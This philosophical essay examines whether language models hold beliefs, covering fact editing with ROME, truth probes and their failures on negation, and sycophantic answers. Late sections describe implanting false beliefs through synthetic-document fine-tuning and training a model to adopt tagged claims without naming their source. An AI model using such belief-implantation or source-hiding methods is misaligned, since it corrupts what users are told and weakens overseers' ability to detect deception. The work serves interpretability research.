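Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, provide stronger evidence of shared structure. They used embedding models, which turn a whole passage of text into one vector. Their method learns to translate vectors from one model's space into another's without training on the same passage in both. It is trained mainly to produce vectors that another network cannot distinguish from the second model's own, and to return something close to the original when a vector is translated there and back. For the best pairs of models, the translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the second model's vectors for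 the same passages.

The translator's success is hard to explain unless the two embedding spaces have much the same shape. A sufficiently flexible neural network can map almost anything to anything, but this one was trained without matched pairs and worked on passages it had not seen. The evidence still concerns only structure, since the method would work just as well between an embedding model from Earth and one from Twin Earth. Someone who thinks that content depends only on relations among representations may take the result to show that the models share concepts, but an externalist also needs to know what the texts were about.

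A realistic type identity would still have to build on shared structure. We cannot expect two networks to use the same direction for a concept, since one can rotate a network's residual stream without changing its behaviour. So a claim that they have the same kind of state has to specify which changes of description to ignore. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes this point about the linear hypothesis itself, which it describes as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same.

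One mathematical result supports a match. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) describes a 2024 theorem about models that assign the same probabilities to the same texts. Under certain conditions, a linear property of the relevant kind holds either in all such models or in none. If one encodes the relation between countries and capitals linearly, so do the others, whatever directions they use. The theorem comes close to type identity for this restricted group. But separately trained models never assign exactly the same probabilities, and a person and a language model do not come close to doing so.

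## Whether a network stores beliefs as separate items

Someone can forget where the Eiffel Tower is without forgetting anything else about France. If that belief is an internal state, a person should be able to gain or lose it while the rest of their mind stays roughly the same. Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, argued that some neural networks contain no such states. They concluded that if human memory works as those networks do, people do not have beliefs.

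Philosophers call the view that beliefs do not exist eliminativism about belief. Most people are eliminativists about witches, and chemists are eliminativists about phlogiston, a substance that their predecessors thought escaped from burning things. A theory can be badly wrong about things that do exist, as Ptolemy's was about the planets, so showing that an old theory was wrong is not enough to establish eliminativism. Ramsey and colleagues think one has to ask whether anything in the new theory could be the old entity, as physicists found something that could be temperature. They admit that deciding whether a candidate is close enough is a judgement call.

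### Three features of an ordinary belief

According to Ramsey and colleagues, common sense takes beliefs to be semantically interpretable, functionally discrete and causally active. They call this combination *propositional modularity*.

Beliefs are semantically interpretable because they have contents, and common-sense generalisations depend on those contents. For example, people who believe that snow in the mountains will make the train late, and then learn that there is snow, typically conclude that the train will be late.

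Beliefs are functionally discrete because people can gain or lose one, along with some of its consequences, without changing everything else they believe. Henry may wake from a nap having forgotten that the car keys are in the refrigerator, but with his unrelated beliefs intact. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, points out that some consequences have to be included, because if Henry forgets that he unplugged the phone, he also stops believing that he unplugged something.

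The example of causal activity involves Inspector Clouseau. A butler says he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he infers that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough to reach that conclusion. Common sense assumes that there is a fact about which belief he used, and that the other may have played no part.

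Many older models of memory store beliefs as separate items. In a *semantic network*, each proposition has its own node, with labelled links to the concepts it involves. One can delete the node for "Cats have paws" without changing the others, or check whether a particular search activated it.

### Sixteen propositions in 73 numbers

Ramsey and colleagues built a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Training adjusted only 73 numbers, consisting of 68 weights and five biases, which are constants added to the units' weighted inputs. They trained the network on sixteen propositions about dogs, cats and fish, ten of them true and six false. Eight inputs encoded the animal and eight the feature, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They stopped training when the output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network,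 called Network A, also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

Network A had in some sense stored the sixteen propositions, but no particular part of it stored "Dogs have fur". Each answer depended on many weights, each of which also contributed to many other answers. Ramsey and colleagues therefore think it makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition "Dogs have paws" played a role when the network answered a question about fur.

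They then trained Network B on the same sixteen propositions and a seventeenth, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no particular difference corresponded to the new proposition. But the new proposition need not have caused these differences, because two networks that learn the same sixteen propositions from different random starting weights will usually differ throughout as well. A better test would be to add a proposition to a trained network and see what else changed.

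The two networks also support a point like Kim's about jade. Any number of networks could store "Dogs have fur", and Ramsey and colleagues think these networks have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. In common-sense psychology, by contrast, people who believe that dogs have fur are a group one can generalise about.

The conclusion applies only if the network's storage is widely distributed and its hidden units do not stand for anything in particular. The network must also be a theory of memory itself, because if it only described the hardware on which a semantic network runs, the beliefs could be in the semantic network. Ramsey and colleagues take no position on whether human memory meets these conditions. If it doesn't, their conditional claim may still be true, but it gives no reason to doubt that people have beliefs.

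### Activations and dispositions

Some critics replied that the separate beliefs were there but hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence across a computer's memory, yet someone who knew the system could erase that sentence alone. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a network might have such a hidden code and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument, but in 1990 they saw no reason to expect one.

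Others proposed that a belief is a pattern of activation. In Network A, "Dogs have fur" produced the pattern 21, 75, 73, 12 across the four hidden units, and other propositions produced other patterns. Ramsey and colleagues answer that beliefs last longer than activation patterns, since people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials.

One could then identify the lasting belief with a disposition to produce the pattern, which is close to Chalmers's suggestion that dispositional beliefs are in the weights. Ramsey and colleagues agree that dispositions last, but object that Network A's dispositions are inseparable because the same weights produce them all. One therefore cannot say that the disposition about the train was active on one occasion and the disposition about the hotel on another.

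This is their most important reply, but it may require too much. Egan notes that the older models did not store every lasting belief separately either, since people have too many. Hardly anyone has considered whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than a teapot, but everyone who knows what the two things are believes that it is. Defenders of those models also treated such beliefs as dispositions. The reply is still strong for beliefs that someone formed on a particular occasion and later used, like Clouseau's belief about the hotel.

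### Whether a cause needs its own part

The philosopher Andy Clark, in *Radical Ascent* (1991), accepted that single beliefs must be able to cause things but denied that each needs its own part of the network. He proposed that a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have dialled without the belief that there had been a crash, but would still have dialled without the belief that cats have fur.

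Stich (1991), in *Do True Believers Exist?*, replies with the case of Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau drew a conclusion from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly rule out the train belief as a cause. Stich adds that such cases are common, because people often have several reasons, each sufficient for what they conclude or do.

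One could repair the test by keeping the hotel belief inactive and asking what would have happened without the train belief. But this requires some account of what Clouseau's mind would be like with only that belief removed. It is unclear what that would mean for Network A, since retraining it on fifteen propositions might change its other answers, and the result would depend on the initial weights. Clark's test therefore still needs a way to separate beliefs, though not necessarily into different parts of the network.

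Ramsey and colleagues infer that the representation of a proposition plays no causal role, since no separate part of the network represents that proposition. Egan's deeper objection is that this follows only if separate parts alone can be causes. Molecular geneticists say that a certain gene causes sickle-cell anaemia, and they can be right even if the chemical structure that makes up the gene isn't a unit that matters to biochemistry. Similarly, a belief might be a discrete cause in psychology without being a discrete thing in the theory of networks.

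Egan also denies that common sense includes any view about how brains store beliefs. By the age of six or seven, children can explain people's actions in terms of beliefs and desires, but there is no evidence that they have opinions about the mechanism. Egan does think that beliefs must be internal causes. A robot whose movements Martians controlled by radio might behave exactly like a person without having beliefs of its own. But this requirement rules out only very strange mechanisms, not distributed networks.

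This is a good defence of the existence of beliefs, but it is less helpful for identifying them with internal states. Suppose the whole set of weights is the only state that underlies both the belief that dogs have fur and the belief that fish have gills. The two beliefs cannot both be identical to that state, because they would then be identical to each other. One could identify each belief with a different aspect of the weights, such as the disposition to give a certain answer. But one would then have to explain how the aspects differ, which again raises the question of whether they can act separately.

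### Keeping beliefs and giving up the items

Van Gelder (1993), in *Not The Mind's New Science?*, accepts that such networks contain no discrete beliefs but draws the opposite conclusion. People obviously have beliefs, so if their brains turn out to contain no separate items that correspond to them, the mistake was to think that beliefs were internal items. Perhaps they are more like patterns in behaviour. Van Gelder compares the mind to an economy, which includes prices, rules and exchanges as well as factories. Studying only the machinery inside the head would leave out part of the mind, just as studying only the factories would leave out part of the economy.

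For people, this response is more reasonable than eliminativism, because we are more certain that people have beliefs than that any theory of belief is right. It is less compelling for a language model, because whether the model has beliefs is part of the dispute. If GPT-J turned out to have no separate states for its supposed beliefs, someone who thinks beliefs must be discrete could conclude that it has no beliefs.

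Stich came to doubt that the dispute over eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs, had a clear answer. Even if common sense says many false things about beliefs, concluding that there are none requires a theory of what the word "belief" refers to. If a word refers only to something that fits nearly everything people say about it, then the terms of almost any old theory referred to nothing. If it refers to whatever people were responding to when they used it, however poorly they understood it, then one might as well say that phlogiston exists and is oxygen. Stich concluded that no theory of reference is correct for such cases, and that eliminativism is very likely neither true nor false. His doubt does not affect the narrower question of whether a network stores what it has learned in separable pieces, which experiments can address.

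### Changing one fact in GPT-J

Editing a trained network comes close to the test that the comparison of Networks A and B did not provide. Before editing, Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to find which internal states affect the model's answer. Across 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL, adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the model's correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one clean state in layer 15, at the last token of the name, raised it by 8.7 points. Restoring only the MLPs' contributions at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only attention's contributions recovered 1.6.

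They then changed facts with ROME (rank-one model editing), the method that moved the tower to Rome by altering what one matrix returns for a subject's key. A toy version shows how a change can affect every weight and only one fact. Let the matrix have just two weights, W = (−2, 11), and let its output be 5 for Paris and 10 for Rome. The keys are:

Eiffel Tower: k₁ = (0.8, 0.6)
Colosseum: k₂ = (−0.6, 0.8)

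Multiplying W by each key, entry by entry, and adding gives 5 for the tower and 10 for the Colosseum, as it should. Both weights contribute to both answers, just as in Network A. To move the tower to Rome, add 5 times k₁ to W:

W′ = (−2 + 4, 11 + 3) = (2, 14)

Now the tower gives 1.6 + 8.4 = 10, and the Colosseum gives −1.2 + 11.2, still 10. Moving the weights in the right direction can change one fact alone, even though neither weight by itself is the record of either fact. The edit leaves the other answer exactly as it was because the keys are at right angles. When keys overlap, changing one answer can disturb others, and ROME limits this using a sample of Wikipedia text.

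Meng and colleagues tested single edits on 2,000 false statements in GPT-J. The table compares ROME with fine-tuning, which simply trains a layer on the new statement:

| How often GPT-J prefers | Before editing | After fine-tuning | After ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| the new answer, for the edited prompt | 16.3% | 100% | 99.9% |
| the new answer, for other wordings | 18.6% | 96.6% | 99.1% |
| the old, correct answer, for similar subjects | 83.0% | 10.3% | 78.9% |

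Fine-tuning taught the model the new statement but corrupted most of its answers about similar subjects. ROME changed the fact in nearly every wording and did little damage to those other answers. If functional discreteness means only that one fact can change while related facts stay the same, the facts ROME edited come close to having it.

### What an edit leaves unchanged

Anything that holds a belief should also believe some of its consequences, as Egan's remark about Henry's phone implies. *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (2021), an earlier paper on editing, proposed testing whether changing one belief also changes the beliefs it entails, and whether it wrongly changes unrelated ones.

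ROME does poorly on some simple cases of the first test. Its links run in only one direction, so it needs separate edits for "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", though nobody who understood the sentences could believe one and not the other. Chalmers adds that the method seems sensitive to words rather than concepts, since it treats "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately.

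Other edits change too much. When Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model's output said he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer, as it had before the edit. The edit thus spread only to other statements about Curie, but those statements were guesses that the edited fact did not support. A person who had just learned that Curie was a doctor might also guess that he had patients, but would be unlikely to guess that he had invented vaccines.

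ROME therefore changes something more like a one-way association from a name to a group of properties than a belief in a proposition. The association is discrete, but it has only part of the content and causal role that a belief about the tower should have.

### Where the fact was and where the edit worked

It is also unclear what a successful edit shows. One might expect edits to work best where tracing finds the fact. On average they seemed to, since Meng and colleagues' edits worked best in the middle layers, where tracing effects also peaked. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this held for individual facts.

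"Does Localization Inform Editing?" (Hase et al., 2023) uses 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly to compare how strongly causal tracing pointed to a layer with how well the editing method ROME worked there. At layer 6, the usual place for edits, the correlation was slightly negative, at −0.13, and at most layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to only 94.8%. ROME achieved over 96% of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1–3 or 16–20, but edits in layers 4–9 still changed them.

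Hase and colleagues then tried tasks that should have depended more on location, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all their tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most a further 3.2% of the variation. The match was closest in a task designed to resemble tracing, in which the model had to answer a prompt correctly despite noise in the subject's name.

Their explanation is that many layers could store a fact and some happen to do so. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contribute. An edit at one layer can therefore change the network's output while the original fact remains stored in another, so a successful edit does not show that the fact was stored in the edited layer.

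This weakens the case for identifying the model's original belief with the weights that ROME edits. The Rome edit also changed the model's answers about travel and nearby sights, which shows that an association in those weights can have many of a belief's effects. It does not show that the association with Paris was stored there before the edit. Tracing is better evidence of where that association was stored, but it finds states that carry the information while the model processes a prompt, and a state can carry information that the model stored in another layer.

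These experiments used short English prompts and models with at most 6 billion parameters. Hase and colleagues caution that their results may not hold for larger models or other kinds of knowledge.

### Separate directions in shared weights

Would facts that are separate only as directions satisfy the demand of 1990, or merely avoid it? The toy matrix suggests that they would satisfy it. One can write W as

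W = 5k₁ + 10k₂

and for an input x the output is then 5(k₁·x) + 10(k₂·x). When x is the key for the Colosseum, the first term is zero. So the association between the tower and Paris plays no part in that answer, although the weights that store it do. Ramsey and colleagues said that this distinction made no sense for Network A. Here it has a precise meaning, and the dispositions to give the two answers are separate terms in a sum. This is the sort of hidden code whose discovery they agreed would undermine their argument.

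Which separate items W stores depends on the keys that the rest of the network produces, as well as on W itself. The same W is also −2 times (1, 0) plus 11 times (0, 1), so a network whose keys were those two vectors would have stored −2 and 11. Researchers can record the keys, which makes them a better basis for choosing a description than a researcher's preference.

Network A may also have been too small to have such a code. Its output unit combines the hidden units using only five numbers, four weights and a bias. Fixing five answers exactly generally determines all five numbers, so a sixth answer can't be adjusted on its own at that stage. GPT-J's vectors have thousands of entries, which leaves much more room for nearly independent keys. The inseparability that Ramsey and colleagues found may therefore have been partly due to the network's small size, and may not occur whenever many facts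 share the same weights.

Still, ROME shows only that a large network can hold a discrete association after someone has put one there. Training may still store most facts in a more tangled way, spread over several layers that partly duplicate one another. The editing results also don't include a test like Clouseau's, which would require a model that could reach one conclusion from either of two stored facts. Researchers would have to show that the model used one of them on a given occasion, for instance by blocking each in turn during that same computation. Success would be much stronger evidence of discreteness than a high score on reworded prompts.

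Some systems built around language models easily pass a version of this test. A *language agent* uses a language model to plan and act, and stores its observations and plans as sentences in a separate memory. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that such agents have beliefs and desires in Fodor's sense, and that their language of thought, the inner code in which Fodor supposed thinking takes place, is English. One can delete the sentence "The hotel is closed" from an agent's memory without changing the others. One can also check a log to see whether the agent retrieved that sentence before reaching a conclusion.

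The sentences in an agent's memory file are as discrete as the items in a semantic network, and anyone can read them. But a sentence has no effect until the model processes it, and the model may ignore it or answer from its weights instead. The memory file can therefore hold some of the agent's beliefs as separate items, though this leaves open how the model stores what it learned in training.

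## Internal signals of truth, and the tests a belief must pass

An agent's memory file or a prompt can contain the sentence "The hotel is closed" whether or not the model that reads it takes the sentence to be true. Researchers therefore need more than a record of the sentences a model stores or processes to find out what it believes. Many have looked for an internal signal of truth, meaning something in the activations that differs between "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and that the model uses to compute its output.

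### Four conditions

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that such a signal should meet to count as belief-like.

*Accuracy* means that the decoded signal is mostly right about things the model should know. It is a requirement because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well. But researchers can check accuracy only on settled questions, where a signal for "true" is hard to tell from a signal for "true and easy to verify online". The two signals might differ on "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", but researchers can't use that claim as a check because it isn't settled.

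*Coherence* means that the signal is consistent with logic and meaning. If it marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false, and it should mark "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. A signal for what is true in a carefully written novel would also pass this test, because the novel is coherent.

*Uniformity* means that one decoding method works across topics, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. A signal that merely marked sentences as English would pass this test.

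*Use* means that the model draws on the signal in the way appropriate to belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If an experimenter pushes the model's state for "Umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, the model should stop recommending the umbrella. But many things besides beliefs affect what a model writes, including the internal directions that represent grammar.

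*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023), an earlier paper by the same two philosophers, uses an analogy to show why the other conditions are not enough without use. Someone accurately forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong and reversing his answers. The forecasts depend entirely on the uncle, but he does not believe them, and he buys shares according to his own view. Similarly, a probe could turn a network's states into accurate verdicts that the network does not use in its own processing.

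Accuracy and use correspond to Harding's conditions of information and use. Coherence and uniformity are additional conditions for the special case of truth, and all four can be met to varying degrees.

### Probes that failed on "not"

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, relied on accuracy alone. They collected 6,084 true and false statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions, and ran them through Facebook's OPT-6.7B. Their probe was a small neural network that estimated the probability that a statement was true from the model's activations. They trained it on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it could not succeed just by learning about one subject.

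Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and also got good results, with 81–83% accuracy on scientific facts. But the statements contained hardly any negations. When they tested the probes on sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, which is worse than guessing. Training on the original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies raised it only to 53–60%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlated with truth in the training sentences but no longer did when "not" was added.

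Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts from pairs such as "The earth is flat" (x⁺) and "The earth is not flat" (x⁻). The probe gives each sentence a number between 0 and 1, and training makes this penalty as small as possible:

(1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

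The first term, the consistency condition, is zero when the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second term prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Training the probe does not require sentences labeled as true or false.

This approach worked well on some models, often with over 80% accuracy, but reached only 62.1% on GPT-J, the one GPT-type model that Burns and colleagues tested. A probe can also get a low penalty without tracking truth. One that did track truth might give "The earth is flat" 0.03 and its negation 0.97, for a penalty of 0.0009. A probe that gave 0.97 to every sentence without "not" and 0.03 to every sentence with it would get the same penalty, though it would only be detecting negation. Burns and colleagues adjusted the activations to keep the probe from using this difference. In Levinstein and Herrmann's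 reconstruction, the adjustment did not work. At the last layer, the probes gave affirmative sentences an average of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. Accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest score the method allows.

Better adjustments might fix that particular failure, but adding more tests of coherence would not isolate truth. For any property P that a sentence x might have,

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

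If P is "most people believe it", a probe for "true and commonly believed" satisfies the consistency condition perfectly.

### From a line to a plane

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a single direction that separated true statements from false ones, using simple, unambiguous statements. A recent recheck, *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), compares their probes with classifiers given only the wording of a sentence. When trained on comparisons of two numbers and tested on Spanish–English translations, the probes reached 97% accuracy, while the wording-only classifiers reached 49%. Knowing which of two numbers is larger doesn't help with Spanish vocabulary, so this is good evidence that the direction has something to do with truth.

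Probes failed to transfer between some sentences that are much more alike. *How High Is 0.6?* reports that probes trained only on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than" scored 7% for a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% for one with 70 billion. One would expect a score of 7% from a probe that had mostly learned to detect whether the bigger number came first.

According to Herrmann and Levinstein, Marks and Tegmark also asked a model whether a statement was true or false, moved its activations from the true side to the false side or the reverse, and checked whether its answer changed. This tests whether the model uses this signal, but only in a task where it has to say "true" or "false". A belief about umbrellas, for example, should also affect what the model recommends on a wet day.

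The trouble with negation has a neat explanation, due to Bürger and colleagues (2024) in *Truth Is Universal*. They found that truth occupied a plane rather than a line. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. One direction in the plane carries t. The other carries t × s, so it points the right way for affirmative statements and the wrong way for negated ones. A linear probe that gives the two directions weights a and b computes

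at + bts

which is (a + b)t for affirmative statements and (a − b)t for negated ones. Training on affirmative statements only makes a + b positive. If b happens to be larger than a, the probe classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one wrongly. This would explain how Levinstein and Herrmann's probes could score below 50%.

Friedman and Duede see a plane of this kind as a reason for doubt, because a whole direction of truth that went unused or mattered only in a few cases would be very unlike human belief. But the plane may be only a stage in the computation. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained separate probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 means every pair is ranked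 the wrong way round. Between layers 4 and 10, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" scored nearly 1 on new statements of the same type and about 0 on negated ones. Probes in the middle layers did well on both.

At layer 7, the direction that flips with negation accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation, and the general direction for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about a third, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Plausibly, the model first represents whether Paris and France go together and computes the effect of "not" a few layers later. In that case, only the later signal would be a candidate for belief, because the earlier one would be an input to the judgement.

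### How far one direction reaches

Even in later layers, the direction depends on what the model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of this length scored 0.82, but one trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on the longer lists. The model has the same knowledge of the cities' locations in both cases. A defender of uniformity could reply that a person who knows all five locations has no opinion about the total until they count. But if the model hadn't counted either, the probe trained on longer lists should have found little to detect, unless it relied on a surface feature of the sentences, a possibility Poulis and colleagues cannot rule out.

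The prompt also affects the direction that separates true statements from false ones. When the question "Is the following correct?" came before a simple statement about a city, this direction was almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. With the question, though, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to statements about cities. Perhaps a model that only reads a statement does not judge it as it does when asked whether it is correct. If so, the signal found with the question is the better candidate for a judgement, and a probe trained without the question could miss it.

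*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested more varied kinds of truth on Llama 3.3 70B: definitions, empirical facts, logic, ethics and fiction. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others. This uniformity is impressive, but including fiction makes it harder to interpret. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in the story, but nobody who understands the sentence believes it happened. If a probe trained on facts about boiling water also marks this sentence as true, it may be detecting the right thing to say on a subject, which is close to truth but different from what a believer thinks the world is like.

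Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth failed almost completely in two other cases, scoring about 0.55 on both. In the first, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked them again after a user had claimed expertise and named a preferred answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. In the second, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected.

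The first case assumes that the model still held its original answer. A student who changes her answer after hearing from someone with a doctorate may be flattering him, but she may also have changed her mind. If the model's belief changed in the same way, a probe that detected no lie would be right. Probes trained on the sycophantic answers themselves scored above 0.95, so the model's internal states do differ when it gives way, but that difference may reflect deference rather than mark the answer as false.

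A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so a general direction exists. Ying and colleagues then added directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and measured the difference in log probability between right and wrong answers to factual questions. The domain-specific directions improved this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general one reduced it by 0.07, though both effects are small. The general direction therefore does best on the uniformity test but worse on the use test. One explanation they consider is that the probe formed the general direction by combining specific ones, and that only the specific ones affect what the model writes.

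### Giving a model a false belief

Researchers can also study belief by implanting one in a model and testing how far it generalizes. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) does this with synthetic document fine-tuning. A language model writes tens of thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and researchers train another model further on them. One claim was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. The paper compares this method with persuasive prompts and with AlphaEdit, a newer method in the same family as ROME.

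They measured what they call belief depth in three ways. In *generality* tests, they looked for effects on tasks where the claim mattered only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. In *robustness* tests, they told the model that it had been trained on something false and asked what it actually believed, or had a second model argue against the claim for four rounds. They also checked whether the model's activations for the claim resembled those for true statements.

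AlphaEdit often established one consequence of a claim but not the others, much as ROME did with Pierre Curie. Prompted models applied the claim in their work but often abandoned it under pressure. Models trained on documents applied it and usually defended it, sometimes trying to persuade the opposing model. Letting Qwen3-32B, another model trained on documents, reason longer before answering made almost no difference.

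A truth probe trained on general knowledge marked most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then made the test harder. They put 20 false and 20 true claims into one model, added 20 claims that they had not implanted, and trained probes on 59 of the 60 to find any direction that would expose a false one. Each probe's task was to classify the claim left out. The result depended on how plausible the claim was:

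| Type of false claim | Example | Did the probe expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes |
| Glaring error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

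A probe that exposes an implanted belief does not prove that the model disbelieves it. Slocum and colleagues found that one such probe relied partly on features for how normal a text was, and their training documents contained an unusual number of words expressing surprise. The behaviour of the model with the false law of gravity is stronger evidence of disbelief. It used the inverse cube in physics problems but correctly identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Something in that model guided its calculations even though the model would not assert it on reflection.

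Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a single model to adopt whatever claim appears in a special tag in its prompt. The rate at which it acted on new claims without mentioning the tag rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on documents about 100 claims, and to 0.86 with 10,000. When they decoded the middle layers into words, the original model produced many terms such as "false" and "mistaken" for a false claim in the tag, but the trained model produced about as few as for a true claim. Even so, the trained model gave in to a user's objections more readily than models trained on documents about a single claim.

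Sutradhar and Roger could raise the rate further by rewarding the model for not mentioning where the claim came from, but they warn that this makes the measure less trustworthy. A model can learn to stop mentioning the source without coming to believe the claim. The warning applies to all four conditions, because training a model to pass a test for belief makes passing weaker evidence of belief.

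### What the model acts on

*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, February 2026) tests a proposed indicator of consciousness, part of which requires that beliefs guide action. It defines a belief as a representation that arises in response to an input and guides the model's answer, whether or not the model holds it to be true.

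They asked questions such as "What is the capital of France?" after suggesting that the answer was New York. While the model reasoned, they took its activations one at a time and put each in place of the "x" in a separate prompt, "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present in that activation. The *dominance* of Paris is the proportion of activations where this happens. The table gives the dominance of the right answer minus that of the suggested one, for the typical question:

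| What the prompt adds | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral remark (New York is a city) | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false claim, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

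The measure also predicted the final answer. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues inserted an activation that carried the losing answer, the balance between the two answers shifted in the intended direction in 66.7–85.4% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Noise had no such effect. This is better evidence that the model uses a state than a probe's accuracy is, because the state they decoded affects the answer.

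It is less clear that the state is a belief. The method decodes a city, and a model's activations also contain New York when the model represents that the capital is certainly not New York. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over many activations to reduce this problem. Their definition also omits taking something to be true, which most people consider essential to belief.

### Truth, or what people say

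A direction that separates true sentences from false ones might instead track what is plausible, widely believed or accepted by experts. Levinstein and Herrmann also list "true or asserted in textbooks", and Friedman and Duede add reasonableness. Better data can rule out some of these alternatives but not all, since the people who label the data have to rely on what textbooks and experts say.

Hardly anyone thinks that cakes bake best at 450°F, but after the training on documents implanted such claims in the model, a probe trained only on general knowledge mostly marked them as true. Public opinion had not changed, so the probe was tracking something about the model. A direction that works both for statements about cities and for statements like "83 × 47 = 3,901" is also unlikely to track what most people believe, because most people have never considered that product.

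Both replies leave open one rival interpretation, that the direction might mark what the model's training texts assert or imply, which now includes the claims about cakes. But a system that learns only from texts can hardly track the truth in any other way. Someone who learned all their geography from an atlas has beliefs about rivers, even though those beliefs would be wrong wherever the atlas was wrong. Their beliefs differ from a mere record of the atlas because of what they do with them, so this objection again raises the question of how the model uses what the direction marks.

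### Believing and accepting

An engineer designing a bridge may assume that it will carry twice the traffic anyone expects. She plans and reasons from this assumption without believing it. Philosophers call this *acceptance*, treating something as settled for the purpose of acting. Friedman and Duede argue that a signal could meet all the usual criteria for belief and still be a signal of acceptance, since acceptances also influence output, occur in many domains and have to be reasonably coherent. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, whereas acceptances vary with what is at stake. A probe that only predicts whether a sentence is labeled "true" cannot distinguish between them.

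The objection fits several of these experiments. Slocum and colleagues found that a standard probe marked claims from a prompt as true, although the model gave up many of them when challenged. One would expect this if the model had accepted the claims for the length of a conversation. The dominance scores changed when the false claim came from a better source, which is a change in evidence, but they changed more when the prompt told the model to defer to the user, which gives no reason to think the claim is true.

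The same experiments suggest that the objection could be overcome. Researchers could hold a claim fixed, separately vary the evidence for it and the consequences of being wrong, and see which of the two a signal tracks. The robustness tests are a first step, and they did distinguish prompted claims from most of the claims implanted by training. Friedman and Duede consider designing suitable data a research problem in its own right, and conclude that researchers must first study behaviour in many settings. But researchers could also record activations in those settings.

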